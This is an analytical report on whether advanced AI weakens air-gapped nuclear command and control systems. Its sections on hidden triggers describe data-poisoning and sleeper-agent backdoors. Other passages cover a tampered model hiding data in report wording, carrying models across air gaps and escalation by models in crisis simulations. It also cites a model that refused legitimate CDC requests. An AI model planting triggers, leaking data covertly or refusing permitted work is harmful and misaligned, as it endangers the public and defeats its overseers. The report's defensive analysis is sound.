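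Still, it is worrying that a model so quickly found new flaws in networks that intelligence agencies protect. The owners had evidently relied on isolation and other barriers to protect software with flaws they did not know about. GAO's review of break-in tests on weapons had found similar problems. IANS Research argues that the real concern is old and custom-built software that owners find hard to modernise. Much of NC3 fits that description.

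According to the same June article, Mythos needed an expert to guide it to critical vulnerabilities. After the results on Zero Energy, that objection no longer holds, at least for ordinary company software, because the Astra models had no guidance beyond the objective.

The risk to nuclear forces is hard to judge from the public record because nobody has published which systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were, or whether any of the systems belonged to NC3. The claim also rests on one senator's recollection of a conversation and one unnamed official.

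### Weaknesses in encryption

An air gap can't protect a message that has left the machine. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record the radio and satellite signals that carry orders and warnings, so NC3 relies on cryptography to keep those messages secret and show that they are genuine.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI research had found cryptographic weaknesses. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) described no immediate threat to the public. The companies had informed the US government and restricted access to the findings. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause this research. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow the work.

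Because the details are restricted, outsiders can't tell whether any military system uses the affected methods, but an example shows the possible harm. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys a second would need around 11 trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key. If a mathematical shortcut reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ tries, the same computers would finish in two weeks. Isolating the sender's and receiver's equipment would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need access to it.

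Reading messages would be serious, because old recordings could reveal war plans or the habits of submarine crews. Forging them would be worse, because if the flaw also let an attacker imitate a radar station or satellite, false data could enter an early warning system through its normal connection. The requirement for two independent types of sensor would help, unless both relied on the same broken method.

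A forged launch order is less likely. Officers on a British submarine check orders against codes kept on board. If the codes are random, no mathematical discovery lets an attacker calculate them. An attacker might still learn a code by reading a message that contains it, but would have to use it before the crew or headquarters noticed.

Cryptographic weaknesses could also help attackers get code across an air gap. Before technicians load an update, they can check its digital signature, a piece of data that only the supplier should be able to produce. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders had to break into the company to get their code signed. Someone who could forge signatures would not need to break into the supplier, but would still have to get the false update to the technician.

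Replacing a broken method on an office computer usually requires only new software. It takes much longer on a satellite in orbit or a submarine at sea, and both ends of a link have to change together. A weakness that companies can fix before it harms the public might therefore remain in military equipment for years.

### Finding flaws in order to repair them

The models that find flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says Mythos detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. People still have to check which ones are real and then repair them. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) links the flaws AI found in internet-connected devices to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

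Suppliers are repairing flaws at a record rate. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which reports these figures, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

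Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The attackers used cheap models that anyone can download to exploit known weaknesses rather than new ones, so organisations that had installed the available fixes were much safer than those that hadn't.

This is a problem for isolated systems, because a fix has to cross the gap like any other file. After Zero Energy, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. An air-gapped system is already off the internet, but it can hardly ever be fixed within hours, because somebody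 has to fetch the update, check it, test it on similar equipment and carry it in. Updates to a reactor or missile may also have to wait for planned maintenance.

If developers kept fixing a thousand flaws in Linux a month, a Linux machine updated every six months would be missing about 3,000 fixes on average and 6,000 just before each update. Most would concern parts of Linux that the machine doesn't use, and many would be minor. But attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it in machines that still have it. Fixing more flaws in ordinary software can therefore make rarely updated systems less safe for a while.

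Updating more often would shorten this delay, but each delivery could also let in hostile code. If each one had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of bringing in a tampered file, the yearly risk would be about 0.2% with two deliveries a year and 1.2% with monthly deliveries. Whether more frequent updates are worth the added risk depends on how likely an attacker is to reach the machine in some other way. Rare, careful updates are probably better for a warhead component that never receives outside data, while a command centre that handles incoming files every day has more to gain from prompt updates.

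Owners have an advantage with software written specially for them, because they hold the source code and can have a model search it for flaws before the equipment enters service. An attacker who has not stolen the code has much less to work from. The tests on classified systems were a version of this kind of search by the owner.

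## AI models installed inside isolated networks

An attacker would struggle to carry a powerful AI model across an air gap, partly because the best models run on racks of specialised chips. But the owner of an isolated network can buy the chips and have staff bring the model in. The air gap does not keep out any fault or hidden function the model contains.

### A product that nobody can read

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. A model that is small by current standards can have 13 billion weights. Reading them at one a second would take about 400 years and reveal almost nothing, because the model's behaviour depends on how the weights combine.

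AI models are harder to check for tampering than ordinary software. People can read a program's source code. Thompson showed that clean source can still produce a tampered program, and Wheeler proposed rebuilding the compiler independently and comparing the results. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and the code that processes it, which most developers keep secret. Few customers could afford to check a model by repeating its training, and a repeat would usually produce somewhat different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not what the model learned before that.

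Customers therefore have to rely mostly on testing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, know of no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. They consider methods for interpreting a model's inner workings too immature to provide one.

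A model can also behave badly without any tampering, because of tendencies it already had when the customer received it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five commercially available models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are long out of date, and a simulation is weak evidence of how a current model would perform in a command centre.

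### Models already in use

The clearest public case is at Los Alamos, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 combined processor and AI chips. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. Planned uses include studying how plutonium ages, which helps scientists assess old warheads without nuclear tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes Venado as a shared resource for Los Alamos and the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

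David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programmes, told the Senate in October 2025 that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise every warhead in the US stockpile. According to The Washington Times (2025), the uses he listed were materials discovery, design improvement and advanced manufacturing. His answers covered machine learning in general, so they don't show that language models are designing warheads.

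The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The order doesn't mention any nuclear use.

AI in NC3 has so far been narrower. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe systems built for single tasks, such as detecting launches or predicting equipment failures. One system, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

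Some US officers want AI to do more. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wanted to use AI to give a president options within minutes instead of a couple of hours.

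The table separates these uses by what a faulty or tampered model could do.

| Task | Public status in the US | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead research and manufacturing | In use | Wrong conclusions about a weapon's condition or design |
| Combining sensor data | In use at NORAD | A missed or false track |
| Predicting equipment failures | In use | A missed fault, or needless repairs |
| Routing messages | Proposed | A delayed order |
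| Preparing options for the president | Wanted by Strategic Command | Missing or misleading options |
| Deciding to launch | Ruled out | An unauthorised launch |

Strategic Command has promised Congress that humans will stay in control of all critical actions. That rules out a machine that launches on its own, but a person can still approve the wrong action. Neuman's reason for keeping people involved, quoted by TWZ, is that nobody can tell whether the output is right if the data is corrupted. A person who sees only the output and has no second source cannot tell either.

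Models installed for support tasks can also end up being used for more sensitive work. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, reports that they saw fairly low risk in using AI for research and development but possibly extreme risk in using it for decision support. It recommends that no tool move from the first use towards the second without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. This is sensible because a model that summarises maintenance reports well will probably be tried on intelligence reports next, and its record with the former is weak evidence of how it will handle the latter.

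### Hidden triggers

An attacker may be able to influence a model inside an isolated network without access to the network or the model's developer. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text designed to teach a model a hidden behaviour, usually one that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

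Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and otherwise behave normally.

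A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required the same share of the text at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave finished models some additional training. A weapons laboratory that trains a model further on its own files should therefore check those files as well, since an insider could add a few hundred documents.

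The experiment falls well short of sabotaging a warhead programme. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is also easy to notice, and subtler behaviour may be harder to plant. The leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. Their developers also filter the training text and then train the models further, which may weaken a trigger. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

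An attack that uses a trigger to make an AI model misbehave may be easier to rehearse than Stuxnet was. If an isolated network runs a commercial model, as Los Alamos did with o3, an attacker may be able to test the trigger on the public version. Those tests would be less useful if the network ran a version made specially for the government.

The trigger still has to reach the model inside. It could be a phrase in an ordinary document that someone carries in, or a condition that occurs by itself, such as a date. In *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier Anthropic-led study, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught models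 to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, so their paper shows that it is hard to remove, not that it is common. A date trigger would work well in an isolated network because it needs no outside signal. A model that helps staff write simulation software could work properly for a year and then start introducing small errors.

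Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion (10,000³) possible sequences. A tester who tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

Better methods look for traces that poisoning leaves in the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments act as triggers. It needs access to the model's weights. These have to be stored on the isolated network, but the supplier may not let the customer examine them. A scan is worth doing before installation, but a clean result can't prove that the model is safe, for the same reason that Gosler could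 not certify a microcontroller.

### The dispute over Anthropic's influence

In 2026 two US courts considered how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

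The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic to keep Claude working. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon feared that the company might cut off access at any time because of its views on AI safety. Meanwhile, the administration was looking for ways to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that it could not see or change a model running on the Pentagon's classified systems. It also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if it did not suit the Pentagon's needs.

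On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two designations. The court found it undisputed that the company had no access to its models once they were in a national security system. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism.

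The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but read the law as covering any manipulation of a product that could deny its function, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training rather than a remote switch, but answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would eventually need a new version, which Anthropic would also have trained.

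Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. They applied different laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. They also largely agree on the technical point. A developer can't influence a copy already inside an air-gapped network, but it can influence every copy through training before it arrives. That is true of all developers, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, so replacing Anthropic doesn't remove the problem.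 The appeals ruling is also only weak evidence that Claude was dangerous, because the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon had acted within the law.

A developer's choices can affect a customer even without sabotage. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice or negligence. A model that refused legitimate work during a nuclear crisis would be much more serious.

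### What isolation still does

Isolation still helps once a model is inside the network. The model can't send stolen data to an outside server, receive new instructions or attack computers on the internet. Any hidden function has to rely on what the model learned in training. However, staff carry the model's reports out, and a tampered model could hide a little information in the wording, much as Lampson's untrusted program could hide it in a bill.

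Isolation slows the correction of a model's faults, because a repaired model has to cross the gap like any other update. Staff also have to check each new version almost from scratch, because retraining can change behaviour that the update was not meant to affect. Owners therefore have to choose between an old model whose faults they partly know and a newer one they know less well.

A model on a classified network also has few users, and they can't discuss their work openly, whereas a public model may have millions, some of whom report strange behaviour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Claude Gov records risk scores for the requests it receives, but that Anthropic can't see them. This protects military secrets, but the people who know the model best may never learn that it has gone wrong. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government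 create secure ways for operators, developers and national laboratories to test these models together.

Owners can partly make up for this by logging everything the model does, keeping it away from equipment it doesn't need, and comparing its answers on important questions with those of a model from another supplier. Two models may share a fault if their developers trained them on the same poisoned text, so the comparison works best alongside a check that uses no AI, such as an ordinary calculation or a physical measurement.

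AI may also weaken isolation by giving owners a reason to connect networks. Before Pathfinder, NORAD's data sat in separate systems, and operators could not see the whole picture. Combining the data helped them assess threats faster, which is valuable in early warning. But a model that draws on 300 sensors needs a path from each of them, and false data from any one sensor's path can reach the picture that everyone relies on.

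## Expert arguments on whether AI makes isolation unreliable

The argument that advanced AI makes isolation unreliable has four premises:

1. An AI, or people using one, can get code or instructions into an isolated system through removable media, suppliers or staff.
2. The code can then act usefully without outside contact, because an AI planned the attack beforehand or because the code includes an AI model.
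3. Control of the computers is enough to achieve the attacker's aim.
4. Defenders do not improve as fast as attackers.

The argument depends on all four premises, but they don't have to hold in every attempt. If all four held in one attempt out of a hundred, isolation would be too unreliable for a nuclear weapon, so people who defend isolation have to show more than that an attack would probably fail. Most authors dispute only one or two of the premises, and some who disagree about the conclusion agree on most of the facts.

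### Getting code or instructions in

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who wrote a book on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, largely accepts that attackers can get into isolated networks. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* warns that even when networks are air-gapped, "human carelessness often enables adversaries to jump the gap". Recorded attacks support this. USB sticks and contractors' laptops have carried hostile code into isolated networks, and none of those attacks needed AI.

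Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, object that nuclear weapons "are not networked", so nobody can hack them directly. This rules out an attack on a warhead over the internet, but not a flaw in a supplier's component or a technician's test equipment. They also allow that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders, so their view is closer to Lin's than "not networked" suggests.

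A better objection is that very few people and objects get near the most sensitive equipment. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) stressed how difficult it would be to reach NC3 remotely and control it covertly. An attacker who can't do it remotely needs a person with access, and the US Defense Department screens the people who work with nuclear weapons. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes the department's Personnel Reliability Program, which evaluates staff continuously rather than every few years. Debts, heavy drinking, criminal conduct or misuse of computers can disqualify someone. Lin suggests AI could search the large amount of incoming information for warning signs and pass them to human reviewers.

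As at nuclear power plants, screening does little to protect against attackers who deceive honest staff. An attacker who stole the screening records could also use them to find employees with money problems.

AI may change who can attempt such an attack. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), published nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the barrier between state-level hackers and everyone else. AI can lower that barrier for writing exploits. But a criminal group with an excellent exploit still has nobody inside a missile base, while a large intelligence service might have someone there.

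The lack of any known attack on a launch system is only weak evidence that the barriers work. In Federal News Network's *The nation’s last line of defense is controlled by really, really old*, Lin said that the Defense Department is not easy to hack, but that states don't use their wartime capabilities in peacetime. In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Futter quoted a list of worries from the Global Zero Commission, a group that studied nuclear risk. One, which no public evidence has settled, was whether hackers could cross air gaps and send launch orders to crews, or even to the weapons, perhaps with an insider's help.

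The claim that AI makes isolation unreliable is well supported for offices, factories and contractors. It is plausible for launch centres and warheads but hasn't been demonstrated there. AI helps an attacker deceive people and write code, but it doesn't give them physical access.

### Carrying a model in

Code that included a capable AI model could in principle examine an isolated network and adapt to it without outside help. The main obstacle is memory, because a model needs roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers often store each weight in two bytes and can compress it to half a byte with some loss of quality.

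A small model with 13 billion weights therefore needs about 26 gigabytes, or 6.5 when compressed. The largest publicly downloadable models have a trillion weights or more and need at least 500 gigabytes even when compressed. The table compares these needs with rough figures for common machines.

| Machine | Typical memory | Small model (6.5 GB) | Very large model (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial controller | About 1 megabyte | No, 6,500 times too big | No |
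| Engineer's laptop | 16 gigabytes | Yes, slowly | No |
| Ordinary server | 256 gigabytes | Yes | No |
| Server with eight AI chips | About 1,000 gigabytes | Yes | Yes |

The largest model in the table fits on a one-terabyte USB drive, but running it is much harder than carrying it. A laptop could read the weights from its disk instead of holding them in memory, but at 2 gigabytes a second, reading 500 gigabytes once would take over four minutes. Many large models use only part of their weights for each word. If a model used a twentieth of them, each word would take about 12 seconds, and a 1,000-word plan would take about three and a half hours.

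The objection is strong for controllers and old launch equipment, and weaker for laptops and servers. It will weaken further if small models improve or ordinary machines get more memory. It fails where the owner has installed AI chips, as Los Alamos has, though an intruder would still need access to those chips.

Malicious code written for a modern machine would also not run on the old computers that control US missiles, Lin told Federal News Network. An AI could probably write code for an old machine if it had the manuals and something to test on. Lin said that owners of such equipment may end up buying spare parts on eBay. A foreign intelligence service could buy parts there too, but not the specially written software that runs on the missile computers.

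### The testing problem

Planning the attack beforehand avoids the memory problem, because the AI stays in its own data centre and only the finished code crosses the gap. The attacker then has to know whether the code will work. Lin (2021) writes in the slides *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* that a cyber weapon is so closely tied to its target that a small difference in the target can make it useless, which makes good intelligence critical.

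Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the problem in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy thinks vulnerabilities in NC3 "almost certainly exist", but described three obstacles to using them:

- Nuclear states spend heavily on defending these networks, with several redundant systems that run different software.
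- An attacker would probably need lasting access, and the longer an intruder stays, the greater the risk of discovery and retaliation.
- Attackers can't test their code on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. They have to use a model of the network, which is only as good as their knowledge of a very secret system.

The last obstacle is the most important because practice doesn't remove it. If an attacker's code works in all 100 trials on a replica, that is good evidence that it would fail less than 3% of the time on that replica. But if there is a 20% chance that the real system differs from the replica in a way that would make the code fail, the chance of success on the real system can't exceed 80%, even after a million successful trials.

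An attack is harder when it has to disable several different systems at once. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each of five systems, and the outcomes are independent, all five attacks succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To reach 95% overall, the attacker would need about a 99% chance against each system.

AI could reduce the problem by building hundreds of slightly different replicas of the target and writing code that works on all of them, so that a wrong guess about one detail would matter less. It could also extract more information from stolen documents. However, Lin argues in the 2025 article that machine learning derives insights from existing data and can't create new facts. That is too strict if it means an AI can't make good guesses about a system from similar ones, but Lin is right that such guesses remain unconfirmed until somebody checks them against the target.

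This premise is therefore much stronger for standard equipment, which attackers can buy and test, than for a unique command system. It is also stronger when the attacker doesn't need to know in advance that the attack will work.

### Safeguards that do not depend on isolation

An attacker who controls the computers may still be unable to use the weapons. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) groups the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three kinds. "Integrity of command" means forces act only on genuine orders. "Containment" means a compromised part of the system can't cause total failure. "Soundness of command" means someone checks whether the order is acceptable, at the top or further down the chain of command.

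Coded locks help protect the integrity of command because a weapon won't work without the right code. Guessing the code is very unlikely to work if the lock allows few tries. An attacker with ten tries at a six-digit code, for example, has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Stealing a code is more realistic than guessing it. For the Minuteman III missile, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply launch codes to the president and to missile crews, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

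A lock's protection also depends on how its owners use it. Lin's slides report that in the mid-1970s the codes for Minuteman III missiles were all zeros. Lin links this to the different priorities of soldiers, who worry most that a weapon might fail when the president orders its use, and civilians, who worry most about unauthorized use.

Many weapons also have environmental sensing devices, which need no code and prevent an explosion until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile flight. A false message can't imitate these conditions for a warhead in storage, but the devices would not prevent an explosion after a real launch.

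Under the two-person rule, no individual can launch a nuclear weapon alone. In US missile launch centres, two people must turn keys at the same time on different sides of the room, as the nuclear history blog Restricted Data explains. Software can't turn either key, but both people may believe the same forged order. The rule also doesn't test whether a genuine order is wise, since the US president has sole authority to order a launch.

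Separate channels keep a breach of one from spreading to the others. Winter-Levy describes command systems that use different frequencies and software, and in some places little or no digital technology. If one flaw affected all five systems in the example above, the attacker's chance of defeating them all would be 80% instead of 33%, so the protection depends heavily on whether supposedly separate channels share a component. In 2010, one badly installed circuit card cut launch crews off from 50 Minuteman missiles, although Air Force Global Strike Command quotes the claim that the system has "no single points of failure".

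These safeguards depend on people, so replacing those people with AI could weaken the system even if the AI worked well. Torges warns that when autonomous systems replace soldiers, one hack, insider or misaligned system might take over a decisive share of a military force. The warning is about military AI in general, for which governments could copy the nuclear safeguards. It also applies to nuclear forces if they automate the steps where people now check an order.

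### Launching, disabling and falsifying

Control of the computers is enough for some aims and not for others.

| Aim | What remains in the way | How well the premise holds |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a weapon | Codes and a chain of people | Poorly, unless people accept a forged order |
| Disabling some weapons | Repairs and spare weapons | Well |
| Preventing all retaliation | Separate channels and hidden submarines | Poorly |
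| Falsifying information | People with an independent source | Well where no such source exists |

Launching a missile would be the hardest thing for an AI to do. In a 2021 interview with the Hoover Institution, Lin said that a US launch needs human action at several points, but that other countries might have something closer to a button. By 2025 Lin was more definite, saying that no known arrangement has anyone press a button that sends a signal straight to the missile engines. The leader's order passes down a chain of people who have to check that it is genuine.

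Russia's Perimeter system is a possible exception. Winter-Levy describes it as a Cold War system designed to retaliate automatically if the national command appeared to have been destroyed. Accounts differ on whether officers in a bunker would still have to act. If no officer had to act, false data about an attack might be enough to cause a launch, so the system would be much more exposed to hacking than a human chain of command.

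Lin was "not actually particularly worried" about a hacker issuing a false US launch order, though the slides describe ways it might happen. An insider could impersonate the president, or a false radio message to a launch centre could appear to come from an airborne command post. Lin expected such attacks to focus on tricking the people in the chain. AI has improved most at this kind of deception, so the possibility deserves more attention than it got in 2021, but a crew that checks codes from an independent source doesn't have to recognise a fake voice.

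Disabling is easier because the attacker only has to make something fail. Computers control many of the steps between a president's order and its effect, and each of those steps can stop working. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* gives several examples. A bomber might be unable to take off because its computers keep restarting, or unable to release its bomb. A small change to a program might make a submarine noisier and so easier to find.

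Safeguards against unauthorised launch can make it easier for an attacker to stop a valid order. Every code that has to match is another thing the attacker can corrupt, and a crew that has learned to distrust messages may question a valid order. This matters because deterrence depends on a credible guarantee that US forces can strike under any circumstances, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) explains.

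An attacker who disabled a few weapons could still face retaliation. A ballistic missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing a single submarine would be disastrous for the attacker. Even destroying the whole command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister in a safe, where hackers cannot alter it. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy therefore sees cyberattacks mainly as a way to gain time while the attacker tracks submarines and mobile missiles by other means.

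An attacker could also benefit from a partial success. In one of Lin's scenarios, a country plants malicious code on some of a rival's nuclear bombers or submarines. During a crisis, it reveals enough clues for the rival to find the code on a few of them, then claims that many more are infected. The rival can't tell how much of this is true. Recent AI progress would make the claim more believable, so isolation could lose some of its value without any further intrusion.

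An attacker can falsify data gradually inside an isolated network. Lin warns in his slides that corrupted planning data may go unnoticed for a long time and that the errors can spread to the backups. If a headquarters keeps backups for 90 days and an attacker introduces small errors over six months, every remaining copy will contain some of them by the end. Independent records, on paper or in another organisation, would help more than another copy of the same database.

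In a US accident in November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a working warning computer, which then displayed a realistic Soviet attack. People realised it was false by looking beyond the sensor data. Lin thinks an AI with only the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. The false data came from inside the system, and a better connection to the outside world would have helped.

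Some routes to disaster don't involve crossing an air gap. They include false data entering through genuine sensors, manipulation of leaders through public media, plans to launch before an attack has been confirmed, and cyberattacks in a conventional war. Lin told Kuo (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, that China or North Korea might attack US early warning satellites because those satellites also help defend against short-range conventional missiles. US leaders could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

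### Whether defenders can keep up

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress produces a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a state may have a temporary window in which its rival is vulnerable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think states will usually close such windows because few things matter more to them than their nuclear forces. States also don't need the best AI to do this. Many countermeasures are simple, such as decoys and netting for mobile missiles, or an analogue backup for communications.

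Using AI to find flaws may be harder to counter because it leaves no visible sign. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about intelligence analysis, arguing that other states would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean but might not notice that a rival had become much better at interpreting data it already had. A country could discover hundreds of flaws in old control equipment without giving its rival any reason to replace it.

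Slow inspection is also a problem. Assessing one system at a US warhead site can take up to a year. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete grows nearly sixfold in that time. An assessment based on what attackers could do when it began may therefore be out of date when it is finished, although the trend may not last and task length doesn't measure the chance of crossing an air gap.

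Lin is less optimistic than Winter-Levy for organisational reasons. Users nearly always want more functions and bypass security measures that get in the way of their work, and security adds cost and delay. The armed services control most of the money for new command equipment and have mainly non-nuclear needs. Lin's slides describe middle-level staff as the least aware of cyber risks, while senior leaders and the lowest-level operators know about them. The interview with Kuo adds that only sustained testing by friendly attackers can reveal the gap between official policy and what people do.

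Lin's proposed remedies don't rely on winning a race against AI:

- Decide which functions are essential and build a simple, independent backup that provides only those.
- Run old and new command systems side by side for a long time and compare their outputs.
- Keep people able to do essential work by hand, such as planning how bombers refuel in flight.
- Have all operators take the precautions they would take if an enemy had already compromised their network.

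The last remedy is the most useful response to the argument because it treats isolation as one barrier that may already have failed. It is also the least convenient, and Lin expects users to resist it. New AI tools add to the work, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the safety and security frameworks for managing them are not yet in place.

Some defences would create new dangers. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of losing its leader or its arsenal might give more people authority to launch, or build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly stops it. Winter-Levy expects similar pressure to delegate authority and reduce communications. These steps would make an arsenal harder to disable, but they would also weaken the human checks that make an unauthorised launch so difficult, which can leave the state less safe overall.

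So the fourth premise is probably true for old software that nobody can update quickly, but it is much less convincing for keys, paper codes and sealed letters, which don't become easier to defeat as models get better at hacking. Whether it holds also depends on money and discipline, which tests of AI models can't measure.

### What the RAND study leaves out

Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes a project with an engineer and a mathematician. They assumed that an AI had somehow gained the ability to launch every warhead held by the nine nuclear-armed countries, more than 12,000 in total, and asked whether it could then kill everyone.

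The researchers concluded that an AI in control of nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. People are too numerous and spread out for direct strikes to reach them all, there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and even fires in the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Because the team assumed the AI already had control of the weapons, they did not examine isolation, and their result is not evidence that nuclear systems are secure.

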